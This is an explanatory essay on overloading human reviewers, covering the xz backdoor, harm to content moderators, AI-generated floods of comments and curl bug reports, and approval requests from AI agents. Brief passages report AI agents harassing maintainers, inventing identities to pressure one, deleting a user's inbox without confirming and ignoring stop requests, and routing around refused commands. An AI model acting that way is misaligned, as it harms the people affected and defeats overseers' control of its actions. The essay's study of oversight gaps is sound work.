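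Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor in March 2024. While measuring small changes in the database's speed, Freund noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. Freund also remembered an odd error that had appeared in earlier tests after an update to xz. Freund investigated, found the hidden code, and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoor had reached mainly test and early-release versions of Linux, not the stable versions that most servers run.

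Freund was not reviewing xz and had no duty to do so. A slightly more efficient backdoor might not have caused a noticeable delay, and the project's own review had already failed because the attacker took part in it.

The messages, the changes to the software and the backdoor's workings are all public. There is no reasonable doubt that whoever controlled the Jia Tan account in early 2024 planted the backdoor, but the account's owner is unknown. Many security researchers suspect a government because the work took years of patience and considerable skill, though they are inferring this from how the attacker worked. The time zones recorded with Jia Tan's changes mostly match China and occasionally Eastern Europe, but anyone can alter such records.

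The link between Jia Tan and the people who complained is also an inference, though a stronger one. Kumar and Ens have almost no other known presence online, their email addresses followed similar patterns, and both pushed for the outcome Jia Tan needed. They fell silent after Collin agreed to share control. No published technical evidence, such as a shared internet address, ties the accounts together, and real users of free software also write rude and impatient messages. By contrast, when an AI agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer in July 2026, AISI could trace them to the agent because it was running the experiment.

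The effect of the pressure is harder to judge. Collin was already working with Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and an overworked volunteer might have welcomed a competent helper without them. But the complaints made it harder to carry on alone, while Jia Tan's months of useful contributions made it look safe to share control. The complaints were about how the whole project was run, so Collin could not stop them by refusing a single request. Handing over some of the work was the easiest way to end them, and would have been sensible if Jia Tan had been genuine.

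Others may have tried the same approach elsewhere. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript software, reported similar emails from people with different names. The senders urged it to fix unspecified critical weaknesses in one of its projects and wanted to become maintainers, although they had done little work on the project. The foundation refused. Unlike Collin, the recipients sat on a council that could discuss the emails, and they had just read about xz.

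## Harm to and harassment of content moderators, 2014 to today

In 2014, anonymous users repeatedly posted violent pornographic images in the comment sections of Jezebel, an American website aimed at women. Staff had to look at each image to delete it, and blocking an account achieved little because the sender could open another. In August, staff complained publicly that their employer, Gawker Media, was not dealing with the problem. Gawker then temporarily stopped readers from posting images and moved comments from unapproved accounts into a separate queue.

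Content moderators decide which posts may stay on an online platform. The disturbing material they see can injure them, even though most of it comes from people who never think about moderators. Moderators also face harassment from people who resent their decisions, and many work under conditions that make both harms worse, such as low pay, strict quotas or too little time. Harassment is more useful than disturbing material to an attacker who wants to influence one decision, because it can target the person making that decision.

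Facebook and similar platforms pay moderators, mostly through contractors, to review queues of reported posts. Reddit and Twitch rely heavily on volunteers who run communities they belong to. Research on paid moderators has mostly examined harm from the material they review, while research on volunteers has focused on harassment by other people.

### Injury from the material

Paid moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to Spence and DeMarco's *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025). The researchers surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% had scores typical of clinical depression. In the researchers' earlier surveys, which anyone online could answer, 35% had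 moderate to severe distress. Unusually distressed people may have been more likely to answer those surveys, but this bias is less of a concern when 80% of a company's moderators take part.

Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

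A survey of only moderators can't show that moderation caused their distress, because some may have been unwell before they started, and other jobs with similar pay and hours might be just as bad. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. The two groups had similar incomes, hours and education. Everyone filled in questionnaires, and trained clinical interviewers assessed them for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions.

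| Result | Moderators (19) | Comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD according to interviewers | 5% (1 person) | 0% |
| Above the questionnaire's threshold for depression | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder according to interviewers | 16% (3 people) | 0% |
| Past major depression according to interviewers | 58% | 27% |
| Hazardous drinking | 11% | 38% |

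Five moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The same team also surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the threshold for PTSD, and nearly half scored above the threshold for depression. Nobody interviewed these moderators, so the share who would be diagnosed with either condition could be much lower.

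The interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as far more severe than the comparison group's, but the method exaggerates this difference. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people who'd had a qualifying traumatic experience, which for moderators can include images seen at work. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one person in the comparison group did. The comparison group's average was 0.04 on an 80-point scale, which would result if one person scored 1 and the other 25 scored 0.

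The difference in current mood disorders depends on three people, and the groups no longer differed in depression three months later. Far more moderators than people in the comparison group had suffered major depression in the past. The work may have caused some of that, or people with a history of depression may be more likely to take such jobs. Gauthier and colleagues did not assess the moderators before they started the work, and say their results do not establish a cause.

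They also found no clear link between symptoms and how many hours a day moderators spent on distressing material, which seems to contradict Spence and DeMarco. Most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on it, perhaps because employers limited the time, so the study can't show what eight hours would do. Negative thoughts such as "I am a failure" predicted PTSD and depression best, but such thoughts are a common part of depression. Moderators who had a lower opinion of their workplace's culture were more depressed.

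### The Facebook settlement and the Kenyan diagnoses

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them PTSD. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also promised tools that would mute videos and show them in black and white by default. It admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the work had made the moderators ill.

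Some individual cases are clearer. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that a moderator's mental illness was due to the job. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD at a Barcelona hospital. Such cases are good evidence that the injury occurs, but they don't show how common it is.

The largest group of diagnoses comes from a lawsuit in Kenya. Until 2023, a contractor called Sama employed moderators in Nairobi to review Facebook posts for much of Africa. When it closed the operation, more than 180 moderators sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over their dismissal and treatment. In December 2024 the court received reports by Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, on his psychiatric assessments of 144 of them. He diagnosed PTSD in more than 140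 people and rated about four-fifths of the cases severe or extremely severe.

Interviewers in Seattle had found PTSD in one of 19 moderators. The Nairobi moderators may have been sicker because they saw worse material for longer. They also alleged much poorer conditions, with pay of about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators elsewhere, and no proper psychiatric care (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One said that on his first day he watched militants make five men dig their own graves and then kill them. He kept working because he did not want to lose the job.

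But these moderators had also lost their jobs, were suing for damages and had volunteered for the assessment, any of which could raise the number of diagnoses. To separate the effect of the material from that of dismissal, a psychiatrist would need to assess Sama's moderators alongside other staff who had lost their jobs at the same time, without knowing what work each person had done.

Meta and the contractors deny the claims and say professionals were available to look after moderators' mental health. Most of the litigation so far has been about whether Kenyan courts can hear the case against Meta. In June 2023 a judge ordered medical and psychiatric care for the moderators, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Mediation then failed, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the moderators'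 suit to proceed, along with an earlier one by another former moderator, Daniel Motaung. DW reported that the group was seeking $1.6 billion.

The labour court had planned to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). In August another 30 former workers sued Meta and Sama over work that included labelling sexual and violent footage to train AI. In November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

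### Harassment of volunteers

Harassment of volunteer moderators is common, according to the interviews and surveys that Spence and DeMarco summarise, and some volunteers quit. It includes insults, threats, publication of a person's home address or employer, and campaigns that use many accounts at once. Harassment can also come from an AI agent, as in February 2026, when one published an attack on an open-source maintainer who had rejected its code.

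In at least one case, harassment seems to have been a way to gain control. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, banned seven users linked to a group of editors in mainland China and removed the administrator powers of 12 others. Administrators are volunteers who can delete pages and block users. The foundation said some members of the group had harassed and threatened other volunteers, and physically harmed some of them, to secure their own power. Some editors in Hong Kong had feared that opponents would report them to the police under the national security law. The group disputed the foundation's account.

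If the foundation was right, these users wanted to control the reviewing themselves, like the person behind the Jia Tan account.

### The 2017 exposure of Facebook's moderators

Paid moderators usually have some protection because users don't know who they are. In 2016 a software fault at Facebook removed this protection for more than 1,000 moderators. At the time, moderators worked through their personal Facebook accounts. When they banned a group's administrator, their names could appear in the group's activity log, where the remaining administrators could see them.

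In June 2017, the Guardian revealed that a fault at Facebook had exposed content moderators' identities to suspected terrorists, and *Facebook Accidentally Leaked the Identities of Its Content Moderators to Suspected Terrorists* (Jenkins, 2017) relays its account. The fault affected people in 22 departments, including a counter-terrorism unit in Dublin. According to ITPro's *Facebook mistakenly reveals moderators to 'terrorists'*, moderators became suspicious when they received friend requests from people linked to the organisations they were investigating. IBTimes UK's *Facebook security breach saw personal details of $15-an-hour moderators exposed to Isis* reported that Facebook discovered the problem in early November 2016 and took two weeks to fix it, but that the logs also exposed bans going back to August.

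Facebook judged six people to be at the highest risk and offered them home alarm systems, transport to work and counselling. One of the six, an Iraqi-born Irish citizen, learned that members of a banned group had probably looked at their profile. The moderator quit, went into hiding in eastern Europe and later sued for psychological damage.

Accounts differ on who saw the profiles. IBTimes UK reported that Facebook had identified the viewers of the six profiles as seven members of an Egypt-based group that supported Hamas and Islamic State. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had found no views by suspected Islamic State members and no evidence that any of the moderators had received threats.

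Facebook's own software exposed moderators' names, and an experienced counter-terrorism moderator left for fear of what might follow. This could have happened without anyone sending a threat or planning an attack.

### Mass false reporting

People who want to influence moderators can also use the "report" button. Platforms let users report posts that break the rules, and many of these reports go to human moderators. In mass false reporting, a group agrees to report an account or page that has broken no rules, usually to get it removed.

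In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that submitted complaints against activists and other critics of the government, hundreds against some targets and thousands against others. Some of its members set up accounts impersonating a target and then reported the real account as fake.

Coordinated reporting exploits the reasonable habit of trusting complaints from many people, which are good evidence that something is wrong when they are independent. If each independent report doubles the odds that a post breaks the rules, ten reports multiply the odds by 1,024. Ten reports from a group that agreed in advance are hardly stronger evidence than one, but a moderator with 20 seconds may have no way to tell the difference. Instagram, which Meta owns, says the number of reports does not determine whether it removes a post, but the number could still affect how soon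 a moderator looks at it.

False reports can also take up moderators' time. Software can group 5,000 reports about the same 50 posts, so that moderators make only 50 decisions. Grouping does not help if the attackers spread their reports over 5,000 harmless posts, because moderators must then make 5,000 decisions, which takes nearly 28 hours at 20 seconds each. Token buckets had a similar limitation, since they worked best on floods of repeated alerts.

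This part of moderation is fail-open: reported posts usually stay up until someone reviews them, so harmful posts can spread for longer while moderators work through false reports. The false reports also make real violations a smaller share of the queue, and moderators may become less willing to judge a post a violation, as people did with targets in the experiments on rare targets. Meta's announcement described the network's complaints but gave no measure of their effect on moderators' judgement.

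### Does harm change moderators' decisions?

The studies of distressed moderators measured symptoms but did not check whether distressed people made more mistakes. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, a third of moderators said the company's wellbeing service had made them more productive, and 9% said they took fewer sick days because of it. This suggests some moderators think distress slows them down, but nobody compared their answers with records of their work.

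In 2019 Casey Newton of The Verge interviewed people who moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in Phoenix, Arizona. Some said that colleagues had begun to believe the conspiracy theories in the videos they reviewed. A moderator who believes a false claim is likely to stop removing posts that repeat it, even when well rested.

Newton also spoke to a former auditor who had checked moderators' decisions. Moderators could be fired for falling below the contractor's accuracy target, and some confronted the auditor in the car park and threatened violence to get their scores changed. The auditor began bringing a gun to work. These accounts come from a few former employees and do not show how often threats changed a score.

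The calculation used earlier for login requests suggests how fear of threats might change a moderator's decisions. Suppose wrongly removing a post does 1 unit of harm and leaving up a post that breaks the rules does 4. To minimize expected harm, a moderator should remove any post that is more than 20% likely to break the rules. Now suppose each removal brings a 1% chance of a threat, which the moderator counts as 100 units of harm. This adds 1 unit to the expected harm of every removal and raises the threshold to 40%.

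The moderator still recognises harmful posts as well as before but now leaves some of them up. Their decisions might be almost as good on average, because most posts come from people who would never threaten anyone. To find the effect, a platform would have to look separately at decisions about people with a record of retaliation.

#### Willingness to stay

In 2022 Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues published a survey of people who had volunteered as moderators on Facebook and Reddit. Their distress came mainly from struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders, and a lack of time. These problems also helped explain why they quit. Better-run moderation teams might therefore keep more volunteers than protection from hostile users would.

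Better data exist on American election officials, whom strangers have also threatened for applying rules. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, surveyed 928 local officials in 2024, and about 38% reported threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, up from 30% a year earlier. Turnover has also risen. Joshua Ferrer, Daniel Thompson and Rachel Orey found that 39% of chief local election officials in 2022 had taken over within the previous four years, up from 28% in 2004.

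Threats may not be the main cause of these departures. Turnover was already rising well before threats became widespread in 2020, and retirements and a growing workload may explain much of it. The comparison with moderators is also imperfect, because election officials are public figures with more legal protection. The Brennan Center's survey did not test whether threatened officials made different decisions.

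### Trials of protection

Several teams have tried to make the material less vivid. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed an experiment in which online workers would judge both blurred and unblurred images. Two of its authors later tested blurring that moderators could remove from parts of an image. The blurring reduced emotional distress without making moderators slower or less accurate.

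*HateBuffer* (2025) reviews this work and similar trials. Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan ran one in a working review operation, which makes it more convincing than most. Greyscale and blurred images led to more positive emotions without harming moderators' performance, but the researchers recommended greyscale because reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. In a trial with video, blurring and greyscale left accuracy about the same, but moderators thought turning the footage into a cartoon effectively reduced negative feelings.

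For hateful text, software called HateBuffer softens offensive wording and hides whom a comment is attacking, though moderators can still reveal the original. In a simulated moderation task with 80 people, it did not improve mood or reduce fatigue, although people said in interviews that it felt protective. It did not reduce accuracy, and users caught slightly more of the hateful comments. But they also rated the comments as less severe, which could be a problem on platforms that use severity to decide which posts to escalate or which users to ban.

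These trials mostly used short sessions, so they measured immediate feelings rather than PTSD or depression. If harmful posts made up a large share of the test items, the results may also overstate how many a moderator would catch with blurring on when such posts are rare.

Pleasant pictures have worked less well. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) tested whether viewing cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks from moderating would reduce stress. The images had no positive effect, according to *HateBuffer*. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) add in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* that people with at least two years' moderation experience reported more stress after seeing the images.

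Shorter exposure might reduce distress, since Spence and DeMarco found the most distress among moderators who saw disturbing material daily. But their study and Gauthier and colleagues' were both observational, so neither can show what effect cutting hours would have. Employers could also reduce exposure by helping moderators decide faster. Earlier research cited in *HateBuffer* found that explaining why a post breaks the rules can speed up these decisions.

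#### Counselling and training

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering, but no less general distress. Those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes other reasons why moderators avoid counselling. Some fear traumatising the counsellor, some want to leave work at work, and contract workers may lack insurance. It also cites a study in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, but using mental health services was not.

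Savio and colleagues, who work for the contractor TaskUs, followed moderators there through the company's resilience training. Over about a year, the moderators' average secondary trauma score hardly changed, going from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. Average burnout rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0, although the study's abstract lists it among the measures that declined.

Stable scores could mean the training helped if moderators normally get worse, but there was no untrained group to show whether they do. Only 131 of the 311 moderators took the final survey. Some of the other 180 may have quit, while others had joined too late or did not reply. The published averages imply that these 180 began with an average burnout score of about 18.0, compared with 16.9 for those who took the final survey. The gap could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if people close to burnout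 were more likely to leave.

#### Anonymity

After the leak, Facebook began testing work accounts with no link to moderators' personal profiles. One of the exposed moderators had said, "They should have let us use fake profiles." Researchers have not run trials of separate accounts, as they have of blurring, so they don't know how much separate accounts improve moderators' wellbeing. The accounts should have little effect on accuracy, because moderators still see the same posts.

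Volunteers find it harder to stay anonymous because their authority often depends on a reputation built under one username. They can keep that username separate from their real name, but a determined harasser may be able to identify them from personal details in years of posts.

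## Machine-written submissions that exhaust reviewers, 2017 to 2026

The organisers of a mass-reporting campaign need many people to file complaints, and software can group similar complaints. One person using an AI model that writes text can produce thousands of submissions, each worded differently. Producing a plausible bug report, research paper or letter to a regulator now takes almost no effort, but an expert still has to spend time judging it.

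Suppose a researcher needs four hours to find and report a flaw in a program, and a maintainer needs one hour to check the report. The researcher then switches to an AI model and spends two minutes on each report.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's time per report | 4 hours | 2 minutes |
| Maintainer's time per report | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Reports the researcher can send in an eight-hour day | 2 | 240 |
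| Time the maintainer needs to check them | 2 hours | 30 working days |

One person using AI can produce enough submissions in 16 minutes to fill a maintainer's day, which would take four researchers working full time without AI.

The effort of writing also used to discourage poor submissions, since a researcher who had to spend four hours on a report had a reason to check that the flaw was real. A maintainer who takes an hour to check each report spends six hours for every real flaw if one report in six is real, and 25 hours if one in 25 is.

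In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, a collection of evidence from many fields, Narayanan writes that cover letters offer the best measurement of this loss. Cui, Dias and Ye studied five million cover letters sent to employers on Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a reply by about half. But the correlation between how well a letter suited the job and whether the employer replied fell by about half, and employers relied more on applicants' work history.

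### The fake comments of 2017

People could fabricate submissions in bulk before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, invited comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. These barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or from charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

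Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six companies to collect comments from consumers by offering prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead made up comments and signed them with real people's names. One used personal details stolen in a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. Three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

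The FCC received even more fake comments supporting net neutrality. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million under false names, and an unidentified source sent another 1.6 million. With 8.5 million fake comments against net neutrality and 9.3 million for it, the FCC could learn almost nothing about public opinion by counting comments.

According to internal documents that Arbel quotes, the industry campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, so the number of its comments mattered more than whether the FCC read them. But submitting so many comments also makes the ones worth reading harder to find. Only about 800,000 of the comments the FCC received were unique, meaning neither computer-written nor based on a form letter, according to Herz in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*. At two minutes each, even those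 would take one person about 13 working years to read.

Form letters are easy to recognise, but a later campaign in California used CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing a different letter for each sender. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area was considering fees on gas heaters. It usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 messages opposing the fees through CiviClick. Its staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the messages. The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five.

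Government Technology's article on this case, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, does not quite support its headline. Agency insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the board. But nobody established how the campaign had used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many messages were fake. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such rule in court.

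### False bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. From 2019 it paid rewards, called bug bounties, to people who reported security flaws. They ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In 2025 a security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

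In a talk covered by Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Stenberg said that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. One report from May 2025 described a supposed new way to attack curl and included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. The function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Stenberg admitted to wasting far too much time on the report.

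In one week that December, the team received 12 reports through HackerOne, the website that handled its bounty, and confirmed none of them. In *Daniel's week* for December 20, 2025, Stenberg complained that he had done little that week except deal with security reports, although some good ones had also arrived by email. At two minutes each, the 12 reports would have taken their senders 24 minutes. According to Stenberg, nine more arrived the following week, of which one was real and the longest ran to 736 lines.

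The curl team first tried to change how reporters behaved. It asked them to declare any use of AI, and three or four did before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bug bounties.

The number of reports fell at first, but Stenberg cautioned in February that this might be temporary. The team had moved its reporting page to another website at the same time, and false reports were already arriving there. Removing the reward could not help projects that had never offered one. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said reports to one such project had risen by 600%.

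### When the reports improved

In March 2026 the curl project moved back to HackerOne, still without a bounty, and found that the false reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026) announced in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but that 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reporters were using AI.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
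|---|---|---|
| Before the flood of AI reports | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 17% |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 3 or 4 a week, rising to 12 in one December week | 3% to 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15% to 16% |

Better AI models probably explain more of this improvement than the end of the bounty. Stenberg asked other open-source developers whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they did. The poll was informal, and developers with the problem were more likely to answer, but ending curl's bounty can't have improved reports to Firefox.

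The better reports made the team's workload heavier. A maintainer can close a false report after showing that it is wrong, but for a real vulnerability someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, publish an explanation, and discuss all this with the reporter. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on security reports, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly two a week, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May.

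Rejecting a report can also be slow. One reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because the curl project would not list a flaw it had already fixed and considered harmless. According to Stenberg, MITRE asked the project for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with the decision.

Most people who send these reports don't intend an attack. Some trusted ChatGPT output that described a flaw, some wanted the bounty, and many of the more recent reporters have helped make curl safer. Even well-meant reports take maintainers' time away from other work. Stenberg also warned that attackers can use the same AI tools to find the same flaws and exploit them before overloaded projects fix them.

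In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once, after one of the maintainers had signed the project up. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and the change proposed in the last one would have created the flaw it described. Although 41 of the 45 were real problems, Stenberg said the service greatly overstated the severity of most of them.

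The 11% confirmation rate is not directly comparable with the earlier rates, because the curl team had begun to reject unlikely or trivial problems that it would once have counted as minor vulnerabilities. In signal detection terms, the team had adopted a stricter criterion to reduce its workload.

### Peer review

Scientific journals and conferences rely on unpaid experts to judge papers. AAAI, a large conference on AI, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, more than twice as many as the year before. If three reviewers each spent three hours on every paper, the reviews would take about 261,000 hours, or about 130 working years. Some journals now turn papers away because they can't find anyone to review them.

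Authors can use AI to write faster, but journals usually forbid reviewers to use it because manuscripts are confidential, as Jay Maddock explains in Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026). Reviewers are also overloaded because AI research was growing quickly anyway and universities reward researchers for publishing a lot.

### Ways to limit submissions

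Organisations have tried or proposed several methods to reduce the number of submissions their reviewers must read, but each method also keeps out some people whose work is worth reading.

| Method | What it stops | What still gets through | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions per person | One person sending hundreds | Many people sending one each, or one person with many names | Unusually productive experts |
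| Fee | Careless mass submission | Campaigns with money | People who can't pay, and honest people unsure of being right |
| Vouching by an established member | Unknown accounts | Patient attackers who earn trust | Newcomers without contacts |
| Closed intake | Everything, while it lasts | A possible backlog on reopening | Everyone, including people with urgent reports |
| Two tiers | Minor cases taking up experts' time | Serious-looking submissions | Good work that ends up in the lower tier |

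#### Caps and fees

A cap on submissions per person works only if the organisation knows who is submitting. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, can limit each lead researcher to six grant applications a year because it receives all of them. arXiv, the largest website for papers not yet peer reviewed, recently capped individual submissions too (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*). But there are thousands of journals, and no publisher can count what an author has sent to other publishers. A cap would do little for curl, because most of its reports come from people who have never sent one before. It would not have stopped the net neutrality campaigns either, since they used millions of names.

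A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each bug report and paying $20 if the report proved to be real. If p is the chance that a report is real, the reporter can expect to gain

20p − 10

dollars, so sending a report pays only if it is more likely than not to be real. If only vulnerabilities count as real, someone whose reports are right 4% of the time loses $9.20 per report on average, and someone who is right 15% of the time loses $7. The fee would discourage the careful reporter almost as much as the careless one. It would work better if ordinary bugs counted as well. About 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 described one, which would bring the total to 58% and give the average reporter a profit of $1.60.

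Fees do the least to deter senders with money. A charge of $1 per comment in 2017 would almost certainly have stopped the student, who would have owed $7.7 million. It would have tripled the industry campaign's costs to $12.7 million, which large companies might still have paid. It would also have made ordinary citizens pay to address their government.

#### Vouching

Some open-source projects now accept code changes only from people they trust. In February 2026 the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which someone the project trusts must vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. arXiv has long asked new authors for an endorsement from an established author.

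Vouching stops throwaway accounts, but Jia Tan, who planted the xz Utils backdoor after two years of useful contributions, could easily have passed such a check. Vouching also suits code changes better than bug reports, because a maintainer can turn away a stranger's code and leave the program as it was, while turning away a report of a real vulnerability leaves users exposed. Strangers send most of curl's reports.

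#### Closed intake

The effect of closing submissions altogether also depends on whether they are code changes or vulnerability reports. In January 2026 the drawing program tldraw began automatically closing code changes from outsiders, so it loses some useful help but introduces no new flaws. When curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026, any flaws that people found that month stayed in the program.

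Paying customers could still report problems. Everyone else had to wait until 3 August, and only about one person tried to get around the closure, by email. Stenberg (2026) called the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and nobody complained. Stenberg also belonged to other projects' security teams, which saw little slowdown that month, so some of the relief came from the closure itself.

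Stenberg did not know of any attack that had succeeded because of the closure, though it was too early to be sure. The risk became clearer on 15 September, when an Anthropic researcher reported curl's most serious flaw since 2023. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file. The team confirmed it within hours, but the same report would have waited more than a month if it had come on 1 July.

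#### Two tiers

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to post minor and moderate vulnerabilities publicly and send only serious ones privately. Over 90% of recent reports belonged in the public group. Stenberg does not expect each report to take less work, but hopes outsiders will help with the public ones. The change puts curl's users at greater risk, because attackers can read about the publicly reported flaws before a fix is released.

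The system also depends on reporters judging the severity of their own findings correctly. Someone who mistakes a serious flaw for a minor one will disclose it publicly. Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem. They overstate problems much more often, so the private queue will probably keep receiving many minor reports, which the team must read before sending them back.

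Maddock and Meg Patterson propose two tiers for journals as well. AI would review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys, and people would review experiments and other complex work, plus a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers. Patterson accepts that authors could flood the AI-reviewed tier and that its papers would carry less prestige, which is partly intended. A researcher who can afford only a survey would lose some recognition, however good the survey was.

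## Approval requests from AI agents, 2023 to 2026

People who use AI agents can be overloaded with approval requests from software they started themselves, much as curl's maintainers were overloaded with reports from strangers. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent released in March 2023, stopped before each command and waited for the user to type "y". The user could also approve a number of commands in advance or turn the requests off. Agents that write code, send email and book travel still work in much the same way, and many users still turn the requests off.

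### How an agent asks permission

An agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it. The model only produces text, such as a command to delete a folder, and the program determines whether to carry it out. If the user's settings neither allow nor forbid the action, the program pauses and shows it to the user, who can usually allow it once, allow all similar actions from then on, or refuse. If the user refuses, the program passes that answer to the model, which may propose something else.

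By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could only read files. According to Anthropic, it asked for permission before changing anything or running a command, except for a few harmless commands.

A pause for approval protects the user only if the program enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". But the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing in the program blocked the deletions.

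The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software, leaves a similar gap. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) quotes the standard's rule that "Hosts MUST obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The standard also states that it can't enforce this rule, so each developer decides what counts as consent.

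Even an enforced refusal may give the user less control over an agent than it appears to. An agent that can't run one command may find another way to the same result. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

### The user as customer and overseer

Hospitals and online platforms pay people to check things, but someone who uses an agent is a customer who wants a task done. Each approval request interrupts the task, and refusing one usually delays it further. The agent's developer wants to keep the customer, so it has a commercial reason to make requests quick to dismiss.

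Mitchell and colleagues point out that to judge a request properly, an approver has to assess each step as an expert in the task, foresee side effects, and remember the agent's plan and what it has already done. The request itself often gives little help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Developers mostly use more informative displays for file edits and whole plans.

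*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review were involved in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a Python set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A few cases involved both problems.

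### What a 93% approval rate means

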